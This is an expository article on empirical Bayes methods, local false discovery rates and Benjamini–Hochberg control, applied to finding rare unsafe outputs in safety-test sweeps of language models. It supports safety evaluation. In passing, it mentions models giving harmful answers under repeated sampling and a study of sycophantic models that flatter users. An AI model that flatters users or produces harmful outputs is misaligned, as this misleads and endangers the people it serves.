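# Empirical Bayes and local false discovery rates for finding rare unsafe outputs across many test sites

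## Rare unsafe outputs and the problem of many tests

Empirical Bayes is a family of statistical methods for asking the same question about thousands of cases at once. A geneticist measures 6,000 genes in sick and healthy men to find the few that differ. A drug regulator searches reports on thousands of pairs of drug and side effect for the few that point to real harm. The analyst uses all the cases together to learn what an ordinary case looks like and how common the unusual ones are, then applies that knowledge to each case. One result is the local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular finding is false given the evidence for it.

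Safety tests of language models now produce data with a similar structure. An evaluator runs a model many times on each of thousands of prompts, and a second program labels the outputs, marking a small number "unsafe". Some of these labels identify real problems, and others are mistakes. The statistical methods for separating the two are old and well understood, but their use on language models is still mostly a proposal, and no published safety test appears to rely on local false discovery rates.

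### How a sweep works

An evaluation of this kind is a sweep, and each unit it tests is a site. A site may be a single prompt, a behaviour such as lying about tool use, or one behaviour within one category of request. At each site the evaluator draws n outputs from the model. The outputs differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. A sweep needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the model always picks the most likely word and repeated draws would be nearly identical.

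A judge, which may be a trained classifier or another language model, then labels each output safe or unsafe, and each unsafe label counts as a flag. For each site, the sweep produces x flags out of n outputs. The fraction x/n is a rough estimate of the site's flag rate θ, the share of its outputs that the judge would flag in the long run. This isn't quite the share that is actually unsafe, because judges make mistakes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the judge's prompt.

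In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) reports that safety benchmarks typically run each prompt only one to three times. Broadwater proposes sampling the same prompt repeatedly at set temperatures and treating each output as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, but acknowledges that the outputs may not be fully independent, since they can share server conditions, and that the error bars may then be too narrow.

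Deeper sampling does find harmful answers to many more requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording and drew 10,000 outputs for each at temperature 1.0. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most likely word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 draws, 74.0% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judge error could explain some of the increase, because one wrong flag in 10,000 outputs is enough to count a request. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe outputs on average would count about 63% of requests even if every output were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's outputs.

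Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the published experiment closest to a full sweep, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries about dangerous substances and drew 100 outputs per query (500 for substances that yielded almost nothing at 100). They used a keyword match as the judge, counting the outputs that contained a telltale keyword. But they wanted to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a much larger deployment, so they did not need to decide which of the 10,000 queries were real problems.

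### Why rare failures matter

ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, and they sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), so daily traffic is probably higher now. The expected number of failures is the number of messages times the failure rate, so at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in a million messages would be expected 2,500 times a day.

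Expected counts and probabilities are easy to mix up here. With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues treats the two as equal, an approximation that works only when the expected number is well below one.) In general, if query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure somewhere is

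1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They found that it can be high even when no single query has a high failure probability, because many small pᵢ add up.

Plain sampling cannot feasibly find the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At the lower end, an evaluator would need about a billion draws to expect a single instance. Large developers face the same limit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used model graders to estimate the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments. A failure that occurs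 once in ten million conversations would have a less than 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the practical lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

The failures a sweep can find are rare in a different sense. They occur at few sites, but are fairly common at those sites. A simulated deployment gives a rate for a whole category, such as 5 per 100,000 conversations, but a developer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know which prompts trigger it. To find those prompts with a sweep, the evaluator has to make thousands of separate decisions, each based on a small sample.

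### A worked example

Suppose a sweep covers N = 10,000 sites with n = 50 outputs each, or half a million outputs. The judge wrongly flags 0.2% of safe outputs. At 100 of the sites the model has a real problem, and the judge flags 4% of the outputs there. The other 9,900 are null sites, where the true unsafe rate is zero (or below the evaluator's stated tolerance) and flags come mainly from judge error. The numbers are invented, and the evaluator doesn't know which sites are null.

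A null site then has 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 flags on average, and an unsafe site has 50 × 0.04 = 2. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly x flags when the mean is μ as e^(−μ) μˣ / x!. For one flag at a null site that is 0.0905, and 9,900 × 0.0905 is about 896 sites. For one flag at an unsafe site it is 0.271, or about 27 sites out of the 100. The same sum for the other counts gives the full picture:

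| Flags at the site | Expected null sites | Expected unsafe sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,958 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 896 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 44.8 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| 4 or more | 0.04 | 14.3 |

About 923 sites have exactly one flag, and 97% of them are null, so one flag alone is very weak evidence that a site is not null. The judge in this example correctly passes 99.8% of safe outputs, but there are so many null sites that they still produce around 990 of the sweep's 1,190 flags. Four flags at a site are close to proof that it is not null.

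The difficult rows are in between. No method of reading the flags will single out the 13 or 14 unsafe sites that have none.

The example is simpler than any real sweep because every null site has the same error rate, every unsafe site has the same flag rate, and the counts at different sites are independent.

### P-values, error rates and false discoveries

The null hypothesis for a site is that the site is null, which in the example means that its flag count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a count at least as high as the one observed. For one flag it is 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095. For two flags it is 0.0047, which would count as strong evidence in an ordinary experiment.

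Of the roughly 72 sites with exactly two flags, 45 are null, so the probability that such a site is null is about 62%. The p-value of 0.0047 is the probability that a null site would get at least two flags. The evaluator has already seen the flags and wants to know whether the site is null.

Getting from one to the other requires a prior, the probability that a site is unsafe before anyone looks at its flags. Here the prior is 100/10,000 = 1%. The posterior is the same probability after taking the flags into account. For a site with one flag, it is 27.1 / (27.1 + 895.8) = 2.9%. One flag is three times as likely at an unsafe site as at a null one, so it roughly triples the odds that the site is unsafe. Those odds were only 1 to 99 to begin with, so the site is still almost certainly safe.

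If the evaluator ignores the number of tests and uses the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05, they list every site with at least two flags. The list contains about 59 unsafe sites and 9,900 × 0.0047 = 46 null ones, which are false discoveries. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in the sweep. With 46 expected, it is 1 − e^(−46), or nearly 1.

The Bonferroni correction, the oldest and simplest remedy, divides the error rate that the evaluator will accept by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. A site needs at least four flags to meet this threshold, because the p-value is 0.00015 for three flags and 0.0000038 for four. The expected number of false discoveries falls to 0.04, and the family-wise error rate falls to just under 4%. But only 14 of the 100 unsafe sites have four or more flags, so the correction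 misses the other 86.

Bonferroni's strictness can matter even with far fewer tests. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) reanalyzed a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. The trial's finding of lower mortality in hospital had a p-value of 0.0095, so it did not pass. They argued that in many problems the number of errors matters more than whether there is any error, and that a given number of errors does less damage in a long list of findings than in a short one. One of their examples was screening compounds for a new drug, where a chemist can tolerate some false leads as long as they don't overwhelm the follow-up work.

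They proposed to control a proportion instead. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the number of false discoveries divided by the length of the list, or zero if the list is empty. For example, if one sweep lists the 34 sites with three or more flags, and 2 of them are null, the FDP is 2/34 = 5.9%. We can't observe the FDP in practice because we don't know which sites are null. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repeated sweeps, and for the same cut-off it is about 1.5 / (1.5 + 32.3) = 4.5%.

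That cut-off is far too loose for someone using Bonferroni, because the chance of at least one false discovery is 78%. But it seems a good choice for an engineer who is going to check each listed site anyway. The list includes about 32 unsafe sites, compared with 14 under Bonferroni, and one or two investigations would be wasted.

An FDR describes a list as a whole. For example, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a study of training methods that make models less inclined to flatter their users, reports 166 statistical tests, of which 77 survive a procedure that holds the FDR at 5%. If the bound is tight and the run was typical, perhaps four of the 77 are wrong, but the paper correctly notes that the procedure doesn't identify which ones. A safety team examining a particular site needs to know how likely that site's result is to be wrong, which the local false discovery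 rate is meant to estimate.

### Whether other sites should count

In the worked example, 100 of the 10,000 sites are unsafe, and a site with two flags in 50 outputs has a 38% probability of being unsafe. If 1,000 sites were unsafe and everything else stayed the same, a site with the same record would have an 87% probability of being unsafe.

The argument for using other sites to judge this one is that the evaluator needs the base rate to interpret two flags, and the other 9,999 sites are the best available evidence about it. But those sites may have nothing to do with this one. If 90,000 harmless prompts about cooking were added to the sweep, a careless pooled analysis would cut the 38% to under 6%, and a developer who wanted a clean report could add them on purpose. Bonferroni is also vulnerable to padding because its bar rises with the number of tests, even though it ignores what happened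 at the other sites.

For most of the twentieth century, statisticians rarely faced the problem of many tests. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, Efron (2008) recalls that when he was a student, simultaneous testing typically meant fewer than half a dozen hypotheses, too few to estimate a base rate from. Some of his own examples have 10,000 or more, and he argues that at that scale even statisticians who distrust priors can estimate one from the data.

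There are four main answers:

- Pool all sites: estimate from the whole set of counts how common unsafe sites are and how many flags they tend to have, then work out for each site the probability that it is null, as Efron does for genes.
- Test each site separately: compute a p-value from the site's own count and choose a cut-off that guarantees a stated family-wise error rate or FDR, in the tradition of Benjamini and Hochberg.
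- Model the hierarchy: treat prompts as members of categories, and let each site borrow most from its closest relatives, in the spirit of the statistician Carl Morris, whose *Comment* (2008) on Efron's paper calls for good multilevel models wherever extreme results are likely to look more ordinary on a second measurement.
- Follow up every flag: go back to each of the roughly 1,030 sites with at least one flag, draw fresh outputs there, and let the new sample decide.

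## Pooling all sites to estimate the chance that a flag is false

In the worked example, a site with two flags has a 38% chance of being unsafe. Calculating that figure requires knowing that 1% of the sites are unsafe, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Empirical Bayes methods estimate this share, and the rest of the prior, from the sweep's results.

The statistician Herbert Robbins developed and named the approach in 1956, according to *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014). It uses a large set of similar cases to estimate their prior. Suppose a sweep of 10,000 sites finds 72 with exactly two flags. If every site were null, with 0.1 flags on average, the expected number would be 45. The extra 27 are probably unsafe sites. The evaluator can't tell which of the 72 they are, but can estimate that each has roughly a 27 in 72 chance of being unsafe, without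 guessing in advance how many unsafe sites there would be.

John Storey and others pointed out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which has a purely frequentist guarantee, essentially applies a cut-off to an estimated Bayesian probability. Efron, who calls himself a timid frequentist, finds this coincidence encouraging.

### The two-groups model

The simplest version of the method assumes that there are two kinds of site. A site is null with probability π₀ and unsafe with probability π₁ = 1 − π₀. A null site has x flags with probability f₀(x), and an unsafe site has x flags with probability f₁(x). Across the whole sweep, the share of sites with x flags should then be about

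f(x) = π₀ f₀(x) + π₁ f₁(x).

The local false discovery rate (lfdr) is the probability that a site is null given exactly x flags. By Bayes' rule, it is the null part of this sum divided by the whole:

lfdr(x) = π₀ f₀(x) / f(x).

The Bayesian (tail) FDR is the probability that a site with at least x flags is null. It equals π₀ F₀(x) / F(x), where F₀(x) and F(x) are the probabilities of at least x flags at a null site and at a randomly chosen site.

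In the worked example, π₀ is 0.99 and the two distributions are Poisson with means of 0.1 and 2. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how strongly a count favours "unsafe" over "null". Because one mean is 20 times the other, each additional flag multiplies this ratio by 20, and the probability that the site is null collapses within two or three flags:

| Flags at the site | f₁(x)/f₀(x) | lfdr (exactly this many) | Tail FDR (this many or more) |
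|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The tail FDR is the average lfdr of all the sites at or beyond the cut-off. About 20 sites have exactly three flags, each with a 7.6% chance of being null. Another 14 or so have four or more and are almost certainly unsafe. The average over all 34 is 4.5%, which is correct for the list as a whole but too low for the sites with exactly three flags.

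*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) gives an example from a comparison of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. The 25 genes with the most extreme results in one direction had a tail FDR of 0.105. Their local rates ranged from 0.20 for the gene at the boundary to 0.01 for one well beyond it.

Many statistical programs report the tail version as Storey's q-value. A site's q-value is roughly the estimated share of null sites among all sites with results at least as extreme. In the example, a three-flag site has a q-value of about 4.6%, and a two-flag site has a q-value of about 44%, although 62% of the two-flag sites are null. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) measured this gap in a simulation with 3,000 tests, 150 of them with a real effect. About half of the results with a q-value near 25% were null. The q-value describes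 a list of discoveries well, but reading it as the chance that one particular discovery is false understates that chance, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

### Estimating the local rate from the counts

The lfdr formula depends on f₁ only through f, which the evaluator can easily estimate from the observed share of sites with each count. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how often unsafe sites produce flags, but still needs f₀ and π₀.

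In the example, f₀ follows from the judge's error rate on safe outputs, which an evaluator would have to measure. Efron notes that null cases needn't all have the same distribution, as long as f₀ matches their average distribution. When the theoretical f₀ is poor, his program locfdr can estimate one from the bulk of the data, called the empirical null.

The exact value of π₀ hardly matters when most sites are null. Setting it to 1 gives a slightly cautious answer, which in the example raises the lfdr at two flags from 0.62 to 0.63. A better estimate follows Storey's idea of using the results where unsafe sites are scarce, which here are the sites with no flags. There are about 8,971 of these, and a null site has no flags with probability 0.905, so the estimated number of null sites is about 8,971 / 0.905 = 9,915. This is slightly above the true number, 9,900, because it counts the 13 or 14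 unsafe sites with no flags as null.

This also gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe sites exist, including ones that nobody can identify. In the example, the estimate would be 85, with a standard error of about 34.

The calculation now requires little more than counting. In Efron's analysis of the prostate data, a narrow band of test scores contains 17 genes. The null distribution predicts 2.68 null genes there, so the estimated lfdr is 2.68/17 = 0.16. Because the scores are continuous, Efron sorts them into bins and fits a smooth curve through the bin counts, which raises the estimate for that band to 0.24. Flag counts are already discrete, so they don't need binning, but smoothing may still help at high counts, where there are few sites. In repeated sweeps like the example, the estimated lfdr would typically fall between 0.56 and 0.71 at two flags, and between 0.06 and 0.10 at three.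 Variation within these ranges would change few decisions, so the errors are tolerable.

### Estimating how bad each site is

A developer deciding what to fix first also needs to know how often each site fails. A site with three flags in 50 outputs has a raw estimate of 6%, which is too high on average because a high count tends to reflect chance as well as a high true rate. In the example, no site has a true flag rate above 4%. Empirical Bayes methods correct for this by shrinkage, which moves each raw estimate towards values typical of the whole sweep.

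Robbins found a way to do this for Poisson counts without estimating the prior at all. Let μ be the expected number of flags at a site. The Poisson formula implies that μ times the probability of x flags equals (x + 1) times the probability of x + 1 flags. Averaging both sides over the unknown prior, and dividing by f(x), gives

E(μ | x) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x).

Every term on the right-hand side can come from the sweep. The example has about 19.5 sites with three flags and 9.1 with four, so the average μ at a three-flag site is 4 × 9.1 / 19.5 = 1.85 flags per 50 outputs, a flag rate of 3.7%. The true prior would give exactly the same answer.

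Robbins' formula is weak because it relies on a ratio of two counts, and the counts that matter most to a safety team are small. If chance had reduced the number of sites with four flags from nine to six, the estimate for every three-flag site would drop to about 2.5%. The formula fails at the top of the range, where a site with seven flags gets an estimated flag rate of zero if no site has eight.

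The usual remedy is to assume a smooth shape for the prior. For proportions the convenient choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, for which the estimated flag rate is

(x + a) / (n + a + b).

This is equivalent to adding a + b outputs to each site, a of them flagged. The parameters a and b have to come from other sites, because Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) prove in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* that maximum likelihood can't estimate them from one site's count. The fit has no finite solution, and in the limit it gives the raw estimate x/n again.

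For Poisson counts the equivalent choice is a Gamma distribution. One simple way to fit it is to match the mean and variance of the counts. In the example the mean is 0.119 flags per site and the variance is 0.155. Poisson noise alone would produce a variance equal to the mean, so the remaining 0.036 reflects real differences between sites. The matching Gamma distribution has the same effect as adding about 166 outputs with 0.4 flags to each site's record. It gives the following flag rates, next to those from the true two-groups prior:

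| Flags at the site | Raw estimate | Gamma prior | True two-groups prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 8% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The Gamma prior seriously underestimates the rates of bad sites. A team that fixed only sites with an estimated rate above 2% would ignore every site with three flags, although more than nine in ten of them are unsafe and have a true rate of 4%. For sites with one flag, the prior makes ordinary judge errors look twice as serious as they are. Both errors occur because a Gamma distribution fitted this way tails off smoothly, so it implies many mildly bad sites and very few at 4%, whereas the example has no mildly bad sites.

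An evaluator could catch the problem by comparing the fitted model with the data. This Gamma prior predicts 133 sites with two flags, but the sweep would have about 72, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

More flexible priors fit better. Nonparametric maximum likelihood makes no assumption about the prior's shape and picks the prior that makes the observed counts most probable. The solution is always a handful of points with a weight on each, which suits the example well because the true prior is two points. However, the method doesn't identify which points are null and which are unsafe, so the evaluator still has to state a tolerance and treat everything below it as null.

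One compromise combines a smooth curve with a spike at the null value. Efron tested such a model on 5,000 simulated cases. It estimated the share of null cases as 0.920, when the true share was 0.903, but it also produced two spurious bumps in the distribution of real effects. He describes this kind of inference as useful but crude.

Null probabilities can be much harder to estimate than averages. In another of his examples, an unsmoothed estimate accurate to within about 10% takes about 1,900 cases for the average effect at a given score, and 187 million for the probability that the effect is zero or negative. That example has no separate null group with a known distribution. The two-groups calculation avoids much of the difficulty by taking f₀ as known, so its accuracy depends heavily on getting f₀ right.

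### Deciding which sites to list

Once each site has an lfdr, the evaluator can choose a cut-off from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a false alarm costs λ times as much as a missed unsafe site. Listing a site then has an expected cost of λ × lfdr, and leaving it off has an expected cost of 1 − lfdr. Listing is the cheaper choice when

lfdr ≤ 1 / (1 + λ).

Efron recommends a cut-off of 0.20, which corresponds to λ = 4. He admits that the choice is subjective but argues that much higher values waste investigators' resources. In the worked example, this cut-off selects the sites with three or more flags, about 34 in all, and misses 68 of the 100 unsafe sites.

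A cut-off of 0.20 seems much too strict for a safety team, though it makes sense for a geneticist, who may spend months on a false lead. For the safety team, a false alarm might take a few hundred more outputs and an hour of someone's time to check, while a missed site could go on producing harmful answers after release. If a miss is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, the two-flag sites belong on the list too. If it is at least 33 times as bad, so do the one-flag sites, which means following up every flag in the sweep. Even then, the lfdr is useful for deciding which to check first.

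Some evaluators will prefer to set a target for the whole list. *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing* (Castillo and Roquain, 2018) describes this as one of three common practices, alongside fixed cut-offs on the lfdr and on the q-value. The evaluator adds sites to the list in order of increasing lfdr, for as long as the list's average lfdr stays at or below the target. That average is the expected share of false discoveries in the list, given the data and the estimated prior.

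A threshold on each site's lfdr isn't interchangeable with a threshold on a list's average lfdr. An evaluator with λ = 4 should accept individual sites with an lfdr of up to 0.20, but not a list with an average of 0.20. Xiang and colleagues point out that the false discoveries on such a list would cancel out all the benefit of the true ones. In a list of 100 sites, 20 false alarms, each weighted four times as heavily as a real find, would exactly offset the 80 real finds.

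Flag counts also make the averaging rule hard to apply, because all sites with the same count have the same lfdr. The sites with three or more flags have an average lfdr of 4.5%. With a target of 10%, we could add three of the 72 two-flag sites, which would bring the average to 9.2%, but a fourth would push it over 10%. The counts give us no basis for choosing which three to add.

*Empirical Bayes cumulative ℓ-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) defines the rule as a threshold on the lfdr, which leaves out the whole tied group. The paper mentions ties only in a footnote, because its data are continuous and ties have probability zero. Ties matter much more in the example, where adding all 72 tied sites takes the average to 44%, so every target from 5% to 43% produces the same list of 34 sites. An evaluator who asked for 10% would in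 effect get 4.5%, and would find fewer unsafe sites than the target allows.

Choosing three sites at random would use up the allowance but would be hard to justify to anyone responsible for one of the other 69. It would be better to break the ties with more evidence, such as the judge's confidence in each flag or a few more outputs from each tied site. The evaluator would then need to recalculate the lfdr with that evidence.

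These rules cannot make up for a sweep that is too small. In the prostate study, Efron estimated that about 420 genes were non-null, but only 51 had an lfdr below 0.20. He suggests checking the average lfdr of the non-null cases, which should be around 0.2 if a typical non-null case is to make the list. For the prostate data the average was 0.68, and he expected a repeat of the study to produce a list that barely overlapped with the first. In the worked example it is 0.58, which is only slightly better. If the evaluator ran the same sweep twice, each list would contain about 32 unsafe sites, but only about ten would be on both.

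### A local rate without a prior

The two-groups model treats the status of each site as random, which is an odd way to describe a fixed set of prompts and a fixed model. A given prompt either is a problem for that model or isn't. Xiang and colleagues define a version of the lfdr that avoids this. For each possible count, add up the probability of that count over all the null sites, then divide by the same sum over all the sites:

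lfdr(x) = Σ (null sites) Pr(site i has x flags) / Σ (all sites) Pr(site i has x flags).

In the example this gives the same numbers as before, because the 9,900 null sites and 100 unsafe ones serve as the prior, but the uncertainty is now about which site produced the count. An lfdr of 0.62 at two flags means that, over repeated sweeps of the same sites, 62% of the two-flag results would come from null sites.

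They prove that this quantity is calibrated for continuous data, meaning that a quarter of the results with an lfdr of 25% are null. They also show that the cut-off of 1/(1 + λ) remains the best rule among those that judge each case only by its own result. So a frequentist can use the lfdr without assuming that the sites were drawn at random. The evaluator still has to estimate it, and strong dependence between the sites can make that harder.

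The definition also assumes that the evaluator has no reason to suspect one site more than another. Efron gives a formula for when the evaluator does. If an evaluator thought before the sweep that a particular prompt had a 50% chance of being unsafe, perhaps because it resembled a known jailbreak, then after two flags its chance of being null would be 1.6%, compared with 62% for an ordinary site. Xiang and colleagues suggest using a smaller, more relevant set of cases when such knowledge is available.

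When the data are flag counts, many sites can share a value, and the chance that a random pick from the sites with x flags is null can differ from lfdr(x). Continuous scores avoid this problem because at most one site has any exact value, so it is clear which site the probability refers to. For example, a sweep might have two sites, an unsafe one that always has two flags and a null one that has two flags half the time. The lfdr at two flags is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. But half the time only the unsafe site has two flags, and the other half a random pick has an even chance of being null, so the overall chance is one quarter. The two answers agree only if sweeps with more two-flag sites get more weight. In a sweep with thousands of sites the difference is usually negligible, so the plain ratio of expected numbers is safe to use.

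Guarantees are harder to maintain when p-values are discrete. Xiang and colleagues study the boundary FDR, the probability that the weakest case on a list is a false discovery. An existing procedure keeps it below a chosen level when the p-values are continuous and independent, but they give a counterexample for discrete p-values. The guarantee returns as the number of tests grows. For finite samples, they suggest adding a small random amount to each p-value to fill in the gaps. For flag counts, where the p-values jump from 0.095 to 0.0047 to 0.00015, this would again treat sites with identical records differently by chance.

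Holding an empirical Bayes list's FDR at 10% on average over a prior doesn't guarantee 10% for the actual sites. Castillo and Roquain prove that, for normally distributed data with few real effects and a suitable heavy-tailed prior, a cut-off on the q-value keeps the true FDR within a constant multiple of the target. In their simulations the constant is about 1. Abraham and colleagues prove that the averaging rule's FDR approaches its target as the number of cases grows, provided the real effects are strong. A sweep like the example doesn't meet these conditions, because its counts are far from normal and an unsafe site with an average of two flags is a weak effect.

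### Use on language models

No published safety sweep appears to have used the lfdr to find unsafe sites, but Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used it for a different purpose in *Large Language Model Hacking*, a study of how often social scientists would reach wrong conclusions if they let language models label their texts. They collected 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses, such as the claim that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from each of 18 models, and counted disagreements as errors by the models.

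This treats the human result as the truth, although a human result with a p-value just under 0.05 could easily be chance. As a check, they ran locfdr on the results from the human labels to estimate the probability that each effect was real. They then drew a new set of "true" effects from those probabilities 1,000 times and recalculated the error rates. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion changed little on average, but the mix of errors shifted. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 19.7% to 31.3%, because many borderline effects in the human data were probably not real. (The main results put the same model's rate at 26.3%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.)

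The check shows that pooled estimates can expose weak reference labels, and a safety team could use the same idea if human reviewers had confirmed some of its flags. The check doesn't test whether the method can find unsafe sites. A team that wanted to use it that way couldn't simply run the same program, locfdr, on its flag counts. The standard version requires null cases to have roughly normal scores, but in a sweep like the example, 90% of the null sites have a count of zero. The team would have to supply a null distribution for counts.

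## Testing each site separately with a guaranteed error rate

In the worked example, 1% of the sites are unsafe, but that figure depends on the set of prompts. One team might write some prompts, copy others from old benchmarks and generate the rest with a model, and another team's set would have a different percentage of unsafe sites. Frequentist statisticians therefore object to letting the verdict on a site depend on an estimated population of sites. They prefer a limit on the error rate that holds for the sites tested, however many are unsafe and however often those fail.

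Their standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, from the 1995 paper that introduced the FDR. The evaluator supplies a p-value for each site and a target FDR, and if the tests are independent, the true FDR can't exceed the target. To compute the p-values, the evaluator has to state a null rate (0.2% in the example) but doesn't have to assume anything about the unsafe sites.

### The procedure step by step

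The number of flags at a null site follows a binomial distribution, which gives a probability of 0.000146 for three or more flags. The Poisson approximation gives 0.000155. Null sites with a rate below 0.2% only make the test more conservative, but the guarantee fails if the judge's real error rate is above 0.2%.

1. Choose a target FDR, q, such as 5%.
2. Compute a p-value for each of the N sites and sort them from smallest to largest.
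3. Compare the p-value at each rank k with the limit kq/N.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and list the first k sites.

The limit at rank 1 is q/N, the Bonferroni threshold, and it rises in proportion to the rank. It rises this way because at most about Nt null sites should have p-values below a cut-off t. If t is kq/N, that is kq sites, or a share q of the k sites on the list. The full proof is harder because k depends on the data.

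In the worked example with a 5% target, the procedure gives:

| Flags at the site | Sites with at least this many (k) | p-value | BH limit (kq/N) | Np/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 0.0000038 | 0.00007 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 34 | 0.000155 | 0.00017 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 106 | 0.0047 | 0.00053 | 44% |
| 1 | 1,029 | 0.095 | 0.0051 | 93% |

BH lists the sites with three or more flags, which include about 32 of the 100 unsafe sites, compared with about 14 for Bonferroni. All the three-flag sites have the same p-value. It is over the limit of 0.000075 for the first of them, at rank 15, but within the limit for the last, at rank 34, so BH lists them all.

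Sites with three flags only just qualify for the list. They are included only if at least 31 sites have three or more flags, and in roughly a quarter of sweeps there would be fewer. The list would then shrink to the 14 or so sites with four or more. A three-flag site's place on the list therefore depends on the results at other sites, even though each p-value comes from a single site.

### Why the two camps often produce the same list

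The condition in step 4 is p ≤ kq/N, which is the same as Np/k ≤ q. For a site with x flags, p is F₀(x), the probability that a null site has at least x flags. The fraction k/N is the observed share of sites with at least x flags, which estimates F(x). BH therefore produces the longest list for which

F₀(x) / F(x) ≤ q.

The left-hand side is the Bayesian tail FDR with π₀ set to 1, and the last column of the table gives its values. Setting π₀ to 1 hardly matters when 99% of sites are null, but it would matter more if half were unsafe. Heller and Gur (2012) explain in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* that, with independent, continuous p-values, BH's true FDR is the target multiplied by the share of null sites. With half the sites null, a 5% target would therefore give 2.5%. "Adaptive" versions of BH allow for the number of null sites, which recovers some of the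 lost power.

In the example, BH at 5% and Efron's lfdr cut-off of 0.20 select the same 34 sites, but the two results mean different things. BH gives a frequentist guarantee about the average error rate over repeated sweeps of these sites, while the lfdr is a Bayesian estimate of the probability that each selected site is a false discovery, which is correct only if the estimated model is correct.

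The lists can differ when a sweep includes many obvious failures. Suppose the evaluator adds 1,000 known jailbreaks as a check on the judge, and each gets many flags. Of the 11,000 sites now in the sweep, about 1,106 have two or more flags. The BH limit at that rank is 0.0050, so the two-flag sites, with a p-value of 0.0047, join the list. The overall FDR is about 4%, because the jailbreaks are all real discoveries, but 44% of the original sites on the list are null. The lfdr at two flags would stay at about 62%, since it depends only on sites with exactly two flags. The BH guarantee still holds, but it is of little use to a team that already knew about the jailbreaks. Leaving such checks out of the BH run avoids this problem.

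### Why small counts make BH too strict

P-values computed from flag counts can take only certain values. Three flags give a p-value of 0.000155, and four give 0.0000038. If 30 sites have three or more flags, the BH limit is 0.00015, just too low to include a three-flag site. A null site then needs four flags to get onto the list, which happens with probability 0.0000038. With continuous p-values, the probability of falling below the limit would be 0.00015, about 39 times as large. Because of such gaps, BH's true FDR in the example is about 3.5%, below the 5% target.

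Heller and Gur's simulations show a larger loss. They compared two groups of people on 20 yes-or-no outcomes. Only one outcome really differed, occurring in 10% of one group and 30% of the other. With 25 people per group, BH at a 5% target had a true FDR of about 0.1% and found the real difference in 9% of runs. A version of BH that accounts for the discrete counts found it in 25%. With 200 people per group, both found it about 99% of the time. Heller and Gur note that testing more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem.

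The statistician Joseph Heyse proposed that version in 2011. BH uses Np as the expected number of null sites with p-values at or below p. Heyse's method adds up each site's actual probability of getting a p-value that low, which may be much smaller than p, or zero. Suppose half of the 10,000 sites had only 20 outputs each. Three flags at a 50-output site still give a p-value of 0.000155, so BH allows for 1.5 false discoveries. But a 20-output site would also need three flags to get a p-value that low, and the chance of a null one getting at least three is only about 1 in 100,000. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore about 0.8. With Heyse's method, three-flag sites would qualify if the list had at least 17 sites, compared with 31 under BH.

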